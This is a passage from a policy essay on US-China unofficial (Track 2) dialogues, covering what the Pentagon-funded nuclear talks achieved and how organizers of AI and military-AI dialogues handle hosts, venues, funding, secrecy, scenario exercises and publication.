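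Santoro and Gromoll write that these papers and comments gave valuable insights into the force's strategies and operations. This seems to conflict with what American participants told Wheeler about operational subjects. Some of the useful papers may have come after Wheeler's 2014 study, or Santoro and Gromoll may have used "operations" more loosely.

No missile-force officer came to the last Hawaii round, in 2019. Santoro and Gromoll were unsure why. They thought the absence might have been a protest against US sanctions, but that trouble with customs and immigration was perhaps more likely. The Chinese side said the PLA would take part again when the dialogues resumed, but they did not resume.

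Attendance by officers from China's missile force is a better measure of what the United States could learn than the size of the Chinese delegation. A meeting of 80 people with no one from that force might reveal less about Chinese nuclear planning than a much smaller one with two of its colonels who are willing to talk.

### What $5 million bought

The Pentagon's roughly $5 million averaged about $227,000 for each of the 22 meetings, which is within the range Founders Pledge gives for a Track 2 session today. The cost per meeting varied widely, since the Beijing meeting almost tripled in size. Roberts does not break down the $5 million, so it is unclear whether it includes the studies the agency commissioned between meetings.

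The sum was small by military standards. A single interceptor of the newest SM-3 type costs more than $20 million, several times the cost of the whole series of talks in which Americans learned how China viewed that weapon. None of the three assessments identifies a bad purchase or a misread signal in a crisis that the talks helped prevent, though preventing even one would have covered their cost. The clearest benefit was regular contact with PLA officers whom Americans otherwise rarely met.

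By the end, the agency thought the dialogues were producing fewer new insights about policy. Roberts lists this among the main reasons the agency stopped paying for them, along with China's refusal to begin official nuclear talks. American officials had warned for years that they might end the unofficial talks over that refusal, and some felt they had to carry out the threat. The declining number of senior and relevant Chinese officers also contributed to the decision, as did Beijing's difficulty in approving meetings and the agency's wish to spend the money on dialogues with allies and partners.

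Yao's list of the reasons the Americans gave the Chinese omits the shortage of new insights and the competing demands for money, but adds that China's growing and secretive arsenal required a more formal dialogue.

Roberts thinks the talks lost momentum partly because the American side became less consistent about preparing new analysis between meetings, as it had done in the productive middle years. The agency was therefore comparing the later meetings with earlier ones for which the Americans had prepared more.

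The Chinese postponed the 2018 Beijing round and then would not commit to one in autumn 2019. The agency consulted other parts of the US government, then gave the Chinese until March 2020 to reschedule. When they did not, it formally ended both series. The pandemic would have made a Beijing meeting almost impossible from late January 2020, but by then the Chinese had already gone two autumns without holding one.

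Chinese participants apparently wanted the talks to continue. In the later years they argued that official talks were unnecessary because the unofficial ones worked so well, which annoyed the Americans. This suggests that the Chinese experts thought they were benefiting from the talks, although their government valued the meetings less, or at least not enough to host another.

### What carries over to AI

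The nuclear dialogues offer little direct evidence about AI. In the Roberts volume, Yao lists AI among the topics the participants discussed, while Li Bin writes that AI and several other new technologies received little or no attention.

The argument about quantity and significance depends on what each country publishes, and China publishes far more about AI than about nuclear weapons. Chinese researchers produce more AI papers than those of any other country, and several Chinese companies let anyone download their models, so American engineers can test them without asking Chinese researchers about them. The information Americans hear in a meeting about China's civilian AI is therefore easier to find elsewhere than what they heard about its warheads.

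Private companies hold much of the most valuable American knowledge about AI, and they keep many of their training methods and some of their test results secret. Santoro and Gromoll could say that most of what the Chinese heard about American nuclear policy was already public. That reassurance is weaker when the Americans include people from AI companies. The publicly named members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue include an Anthropic employee on the American side but nobody from a Chinese AI company. A discussion of how companies test their models could therefore give the Chinese more information than they could offer in return.

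The old pattern is more likely to hold for military AI, because the Pentagon publishes more of its rules than the PLA does. An account of how the PLA tests a drone's software, or when an officer may overrule it, would be as rare as a missile-force paper was in the nuclear talks. But the Americans probably learn less about Chinese military practice from the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue than they did from the nuclear talks at their best, unless PLA experts attend without publicity.

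Technical facts about AI also go out of date quickly, and a weakness in a particular model may be gone before the next meeting. Wheeler's advice to be patient suited nuclear strategy, where a country may keep the same doctrine for decades. Slow, repeated talks are better suited to learning about things that change less often, such as who in the PLA approves a new weapon and what its commanders fear from American systems.

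### The 2026 debate over official AI talks

Former American officials argued in 2026 about what Washington could learn from official talks on AI. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said that talking gave Americans "visibility" into China's plans, successes and failures (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). She added that a country that cut itself off could not understand the other's vulnerabilities, much less exploit them.

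Chu described almost exactly what critics accuse Chinese participants of doing in unofficial talks. Her argument is reasonable for Washington, but it also gives Beijing a reason to send people who know little about China's weaknesses.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that some former officials were also skeptical, largely because of the first official session in Geneva in 2024. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted Washington to lift export controls. Diplomats can learn far more about engineering from technical experts than the experts can learn from them. Semafor, an American news site, reported after the May 2026 summit that some skeptics thought a dialogue could backfire, and that the disagreement did not follow party lines.

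In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose limiting the official talks to subjects on which both countries have something to gain. They suggest a modest exchange of technical practices on cyber threats, weapons-related misuse and reliability failures, and would leave out export controls and access to American models. But reliability is hard to separate from military advantage, because an engineer who explains how to make a civilian drone's software more dependable may also be helping the PLA.

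Regular meetings might also be worthwhile when neither side learns much. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* just after the September summit. US officials had announced plans for an AI incident line before the summit. Officials who already know their counterparts may find it easier to use such a line in an emergency, even if they learned little about the other country's technology from earlier meetings.

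## What organizers do about the imbalance

Organizers of unofficial talks can decide whom to invite, where to meet, how people spend the two days and what to publish afterwards. Some of these decisions help people with unequal freedom have a useful conversation, although organizers can't change who employs a Chinese delegate or what happens to Party members who speak out.

Nearly all the evidence on what works comes from people who organize or attend such talks, and most of them want the talks to continue. Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison, such as one between two similar dialogues that differed in a single method. The nuclear dialogues used regular participants, small groups and exercises all at once, so it is hard to say which improved the conversation.

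Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) came closest to writing a manual in *International AI safety dialogues*. They drew on handbooks for Track 2 organizers, their own experience and a few earlier series, mainly the Pugwash meetings and a 1975 conference on genetic engineering at Asilomar in California, but they warn that none of these is a close match. They also had a different kind of meeting in mind, at which mostly technical people discuss catastrophic accidents with advanced AI. They suggest avoiding military uses because people often treat national security as zero-sum, but organizers of talks on military AI can't follow that advice.

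### Choosing the host and the delegates

A Chinese host recruits the delegation and gets permission for it to attend, so the choice of host affects who comes. The American organizers of the nuclear dialogues worked with both the China Foundation for International and Strategic Studies, which Santoro and Gromoll describe as affiliated with the PLA, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, which they describe as affiliated with the Foreign Ministry. This gave the Americans a way to reach soldiers and diplomats. A university center such as CISS is better placed to bring scholars.

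None of these hosts is independent of the state. Wheeler thought the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies seemed somewhat freer than similar institutes because it was away from Beijing. But an institute that ministries watch less closely may also have less influence on them.

Organizers also try to match the two delegations by rank, since a senior Chinese official has little reason to attend a meeting with junior researchers. For the Beijing nuclear dialogue, organizers planned to have a retired four-star officer lead the American delegation. When the Brookings–Tsinghua group met in Munich in February 2025, former vice foreign minister Fu Ying and Brookings president Cecilia Rouse gave speeches, according to CISS.

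Expertise is harder to match. At the same meeting, Xiao Qian of CISS chaired the session on terminology with Tucker Hamilton, who had run AI testing for the US Air Force. Hamilton's natural counterpart would be someone who had tested AI for the PLA, but none of the publicly named Chinese members has that background. American organizers can ask for such a person, but the Chinese host and the officials who grant permission decide whether to send one.

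Inviting PLA officers may bring in people who know how China would use a weapon, but it may also make the civilians beside them more careful. The nuclear dialogues suggest that this effect is not always strong. Officers from the missile force began attending in the late 2000s, and by Santoro and Gromoll's account, Chinese delegates began to disagree regularly in front of the Americans around the same time. The officers evidently did not silence everyone, though the civilians might have said even more without them. An organizer who can't decide could invite officers to the main sessions and hold some smaller ones for scholars only.

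Another option is to add scientists and engineers. Xu and Sun (2024), in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, complained that most participants in recent Track 2 talks on AI had been foreign-policy and military people. They thought scientists would make the talks less political and keep them focused on solving technical problems, such as how to test a system for safety. Sun Chenghao belongs to the Tsinghua team, so the criticism comes partly from an insider.

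China's nuclear scientists had some success with this approach. When they began attending international dialogues in the late 1980s, they chose to discuss only fairly technical subjects, such as the effects of nuclear war and how to verify weapons reductions. Li Bin, in an account that Wheeler quotes, says they used graphs and formulas to talk to foreign scientists, came to trust those scientists, and gained the confidence to discuss policy. Cautious delegates may also be able to discuss technical questions without repeating an official line, because there may not be one.

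The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had more technical expertise by 2025, at least on the American side. Besides Hamilton, Michael Sellitto of the AI company Anthropic chaired a session in Munich. But company experts also have more sensitive information that they could reveal.

Some organizers add a third delegation. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *Code of conduct on artificial intelligence in military systems* came out of consultations that included experts from Europe and Latin America as well as Americans and Chinese. Guest and colleagues think that including people from other countries makes a meeting feel less like a contest between two powers and helps participants defend it at home.

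Brookings and Tsinghua deliberately kept their dialogue bilateral. Chris Meserole said at the Brookings webinar that useful norms on nuclear weapons had started between two countries and then spread, and he hoped the same would happen with AI. Adding a third delegation also takes up speaking time and does not make the Chinese participants more independent.

### Venue, money and secrets

Meeting in a third country means neither the United States nor China controls who can enter. Guest and colleagues suggest Singapore or Switzerland, which have fairly good relations with both. The Brookings–Tsinghua group has met in Bali, Munich and, in November 2025, Dubai, according to CISS. Wheeler calls Hawaii a midway point for the nuclear talks, but Chinese delegates still needed US visas to go there.

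The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has reached 14 rounds despite sanctions and a pandemic, while the nuclear dialogue in Beijing stopped when its hosts couldn't get a meeting approved. Venue may explain part of this difference, but the nuclear talks also included serving officers and covered a more sensitive subject, and Chinese scholars need permission to go to Dubai too.

Guest and colleagues recommend funding from foundations that have no strong link to a political party or to a hard or soft line on either country. As a warning, they cite Pugwash, which seems to have lost credibility in the United States because so much of its money came from Cyrus Eaton, an industrialist whom critics considered biased towards communism. Private money kept the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue from depending on the Pentagon, which the nuclear dialogues had relied on.

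Organizers have to spend some of their budget on interpreters, who Wheeler says are expensive. Most Americans at the nuclear talks spoke no Chinese. Nearly all the Chinese participants spoke some English, but often not enough for a long discussion of a complicated subject. Organizers usually provided interpreters for the formal sessions but not for meals, so the Chinese participants mostly had to speak English over dinner, when people are supposed to relax. An organizer with enough money can largely fix this imbalance, which has nothing to do with the state.

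Organizers also have to stop participants from giving away too much. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) distinguishes the danger that someone might explain how to build a more powerful system from the danger that they might reveal how powerful their country's systems already are. The second can happen by accident, for example when a participant mentions which research areas a company is investing in.

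Guest and Williams propose choosing the agenda carefully. They consider it fairly safe to discuss how to assess a model's risks before releasing it, which uses of AI both countries should rule out, and how an accident could turn into a catastrophe. They are more cautious about some safety techniques. For instance, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes the model easier to control but also more useful, including to a rival's military. Guest and colleagues would add a rule against sharing technical specifics and invite people likely to follow it.

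The same approach can work for weapons, since delegates can discuss what a good test should include without saying how any weapon performed. But a safe agenda offers little protection from a participant who came to collect information, because that person can ask questions outside the sessions, such as at meals. Guest and Williams's advice does not cover espionage against people at the talks.

### Getting past prepared statements

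At the start of each nuclear dialogue, the organizers announced that everyone was speaking in a private capacity and that nobody should quote participants by name. Serving American officials repeated this before presenting their papers. Even so, Santoro and Gromoll write that no participant on either side thought they had "carte blanche".

Keeping the talks out of the news took some more pressure off the conversation, according to Meserole. The Brookings organizers wrote in 2024 that they had kept their work discreet partly to help the two governments gain the confidence to discuss the subject directly. The Americans who spoke to DefenseScoop about the Thailand round asked it not to publish until the meeting was over, to "protect the process".

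Guest and colleagues doubt that organizers could hide participants' names from governments, or that they should try. Keeping names private therefore probably helps the Americans more, because it protects them from hostile press coverage or criticism from members of Congress. The Chinese delegates' employers already know they are attending.

The memos that the Brookings and Tsinghua teams exchanged before their early rounds let delegates who needed approval for prepared remarks get something substantial to discuss approved in advance. How AI fails was a good subject because an author can explain it without describing any real weapon. For example, a memo might say that a program trained on pictures of tanks in summer may fail to recognize them in snow, which is useful to a tester but reveals nothing about either army.

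A good memo can reassure each side that the other's experts understand the danger, which removes one excuse for cutting corners. It does not show that the other side's army will act on what its experts know. Commanders may never hear of the memo, or may decide to use a program even though they know it fails in snow. Meserole's high opinion of the memos is hard to check, since the teams did not publish them at the time.

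Participants find it easier to go beyond a written text in small groups and over meals, as the nuclear dialogues had shown. Meserole said that his group had built personal relationships through side conversations and dinners before the pandemic moved the talks online. At a dinner session in Munich in 2025, Xue Lan of Tsinghua described China's AI industry and took questions.

Private conversations aren't always candid, however. During the nuclear dialogues, Chinese participants often took Americans aside in the hallway to warn them that Japan was deceiving the United States and would try to drag it into a war with China. So many people gave this warning that it may have been coordinated, although they may also have believed it.

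### What scenarios add

Jacquelyn Schneider, who wrote many of the Brookings–Tsinghua exercises, told the webinar that the first one included AI and the use of nuclear weapons, and that she was surprised the group could discuss it. Later exercises covered accidents with AI-enabled conventional weapons and AI-generated disinformation. In Dubai the group worked on AI systems that behave inconsistently and on threats from non-state groups, which can be discussed without casting either government as the wrongdoer.

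Schneider hid which country was at fault, which especially helps Chinese participants. It could be dangerous for them to say that the PLA has tested a drone badly, but they can safely criticize an invented army for the same thing. American and Chinese participants on mixed teams had to solve problems together, so they could not simply defend their national positions.

Schneider said that taking turns writing the scenarios made each side decide what it most wanted to discuss and showed its fears to the other side. She said the differences between the American and Chinese scenarios were revealing in themselves, but she did not describe them. Taking turns also stops the Americans from setting the agenda every time.

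Lu Chuanying is one of the few Chinese players to have described the games publicly. He told the webinar that the discussion had impressed him most, because people from very different backgrounds were working through the same situation. The discussion helped him see that AI could bring commanders better information faster but could also create uncertainty and lead to escalation. He recalled that almost everyone stressed the need to keep humans in control.

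That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Schneider said that a game can focus mainly on competition, but that her group used games to find dangers the two countries share. Players in a game about an accident neither country wants will probably agree that they don't want it. A scholar playing a general can also be much more cautious than a real general would be. Schneider said the aim was not to predict the future.

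### An autonomous weapon kills a pilot

The best-documented exercise, from the Thailand series, used a scenario in which a weapon with a faulty algorithm kills a pilot. The former senior American official told DefenseScoop that the group used such exercises to move "from principles to practice".

The players from the country responsible, either Blue-Land or Green-Land, have to show that they did not intend the attack. The official only outlined the exercise, so the details that follow are an illustration of why this is hard.

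If the weapon was Blue-Land's and its government announces that the program malfunctioned, Green-Land learns almost nothing, because Blue-Land would say this after either a real accident or a deliberate attack that it wanted to disguise. With the pilot dead and relations already bad, Green-Land will probably assume that the attack was intentional.

Agreeing on principles beforehand does not solve this. If both countries had promised to keep humans in control of their weapons, Green-Land could conclude that a human in Blue-Land must have ordered the shot. Blue-Land would have to argue that it had broken its promise by mistake.

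Blue-Land needs evidence that would be hard to invent after the event. Test records from the previous year might show that the program sometimes mistook one type of aircraft for another. Data stored in the weapon might show what it had detected just before it fired. Blue-Land could also take every weapon of the same type out of service, which would mean giving up useful weapons if this one had worked as intended.

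Someone then has to examine the evidence. Green-Land would not trust an investigation run by Blue-Land alone, and Blue-Land would not want Green-Land's engineers taking apart a secret weapon. The former official said that China would probably not let the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, look into a Chinese accident. The United States would be just as unlikely to invite Chinese investigators.

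By this stage the players have moved on from discussing whether humans should control weapons and must decide how to test a weapon, which records to keep, who may see them and when the weapon can return to service.

The same questions appear in *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* (test, evaluation, verification and validation), the full list of 22 practices that CNAS summarized in December 2024. CNAS refers readers to INHR for the complete paper. INHR is the Geneva nonprofit that probably helped host the Thailand round, so it is more likely that the exercise and the list came from the same series.

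One practice concerns "high consequence incidents" during exercises or operations. It asks governments and international agencies to consider setting standards on four points:

- how serious an incident must be to require an investigation, and whether anyone outside the country should take part
- how investigators would work, including their access to classified information
- how the country would limit the harm and fix the fault
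- how much it would disclose about the incident and the repair

Another practice, which would help before anything went wrong, encourages states to publish parts of their testing approach, including how they judge the severity of a possible accident. If Blue-Land had done this, Green-Land could at least ask whether the weapon had met Blue-Land's own standards.

These practices list what governments would have to settle but leave most of it open. The published text mentions "mitigation and remediation procedures" but does not require a country to keep a weapon out of service until it has fixed the fault, as the former official had hoped it would. A joint text with Chinese, American, Indian and European authors was perhaps unlikely to go further. Even a strict standard could fail in a crisis, because a government planning to disguise an attack as an accident could prepare excellent test records.

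The only account of the Chinese reaction to the exercise comes from one anonymous American, so it is uncertain how much the exercise changed Chinese thinking. Chinese experts are by now familiar with the underlying worry. In the 2026 collection by Xiao and colleagues, Xiao Qian warns that governments may increasingly mistake a system's failure for hostile intent. She belongs to a different dialogue, so she may have reached this view independently of the Thailand group.

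### After the meeting

After the talks, Chinese participants probably have an established way to report what they heard, while the Americans may have to create one. One way is to schedule briefings, as the Americans did with the Pentagon around the Thailand talks. Such briefings reduce the imbalance by bringing the Americans closer to their government, and the more routine they become, the more reason Chinese participants have to treat the Americans as unofficial envoys.

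In the Brookings podcast, David Edelman compared Track 2 to a UN group of experts on cybersecurity that he had taken part in. Governments could use or ignore that group's conclusions. Briefings work best on the same terms, with no promise that officials will act.

Organizers must also decide whether to publish one text or two. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams have mostly published separately. By 2026 each had issued its own project reports and three reports on terminology, according to Xiao and colleagues. Sisson's paper on military AI likewise belongs to a set by members of both delegations. With separate papers, a Chinese author does not need approval for a sentence an American wrote, and readers can see where the two sides differ.

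Those differences can be useful. Dong Ting, who works on terminology for the Tsinghua team, told the webinar that the experts had been trying both to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control" and to understand how each country's technical traditions and security culture had shaped its view. A single compromise definition might have hidden those influences.

A joint text shows more clearly what both groups can accept. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025) is an example from outside the military field. After four days of private talks in Beijing on the digital economy, American and Chinese participants published shared recommendations and a list of both delegations' members. The talks covered semiconductors and AI, areas in which the two countries are rivals. Joint work on weapons tends to be slower. Xiao Qian was encouraged by a glossary of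 nuclear terms that the five recognized nuclear powers published in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussions.

Finally, an organizer has to decide whom to invite back. Regular participants come to trust one another and learn what is normal for the people across the table, so they can notice changes that a newcomer could not. Santoro and Gromoll write that after years of meetings it became easier to tell when the Chinese participants were unusually confident, frustrated or quiet. Patience matters too, because progress can be uneven. Ryan Hass said in the podcast that progress in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks has been "very jagged". Some meetings seemed to achieve nothing, and then the group would suddenly move forward.

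Members of a group that never changes may avoid a subject that once caused a quarrel, or defend the dialogue because they enjoy belonging to it. Guest and colleagues make no general recommendation on how many people to replace, and expect the right number to vary. Dong first took part through the terminology working group in September 2023, a sensible way to add someone new without breaking up the main team.

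### Privacy against accountability

Privacy is the hardest of these choices to get right, because it helps participants but prevents outsiders from checking whether a dialogue influenced a summit or whether one delegation did most of the talking. Guest and colleagues accept that confidentiality can reduce accountability in harmful ways, but they think it is justified for the kind of meeting they describe.

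The Asilomar conference took the opposite approach and let journalists in. Paul Berg, its main organizer, later thought their presence had made its recommendations more legitimate, because nobody could dismiss the conference as a secret meeting. But Asilomar was about laboratory safety. A PLA officer would probably not discuss a weapon's failures in front of reporters, and an American officer might not either.

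Guest and colleagues suggest partial disclosure, either by naming only some of the participants or by publishing a short summary afterwards. CISS publishes short notices that list the topics and sometimes name speakers. The organizers of the digital economy talks published every name but kept the discussion off the record.

For talks on military AI, a notice could also state who paid and how many serving officers or officials attended from each country. Readers could then tell whether a meeting was really Track 2 and how much the delegations differed in their government ties. But if only one PLA officer attended, that number might let others in the field guess who it was.
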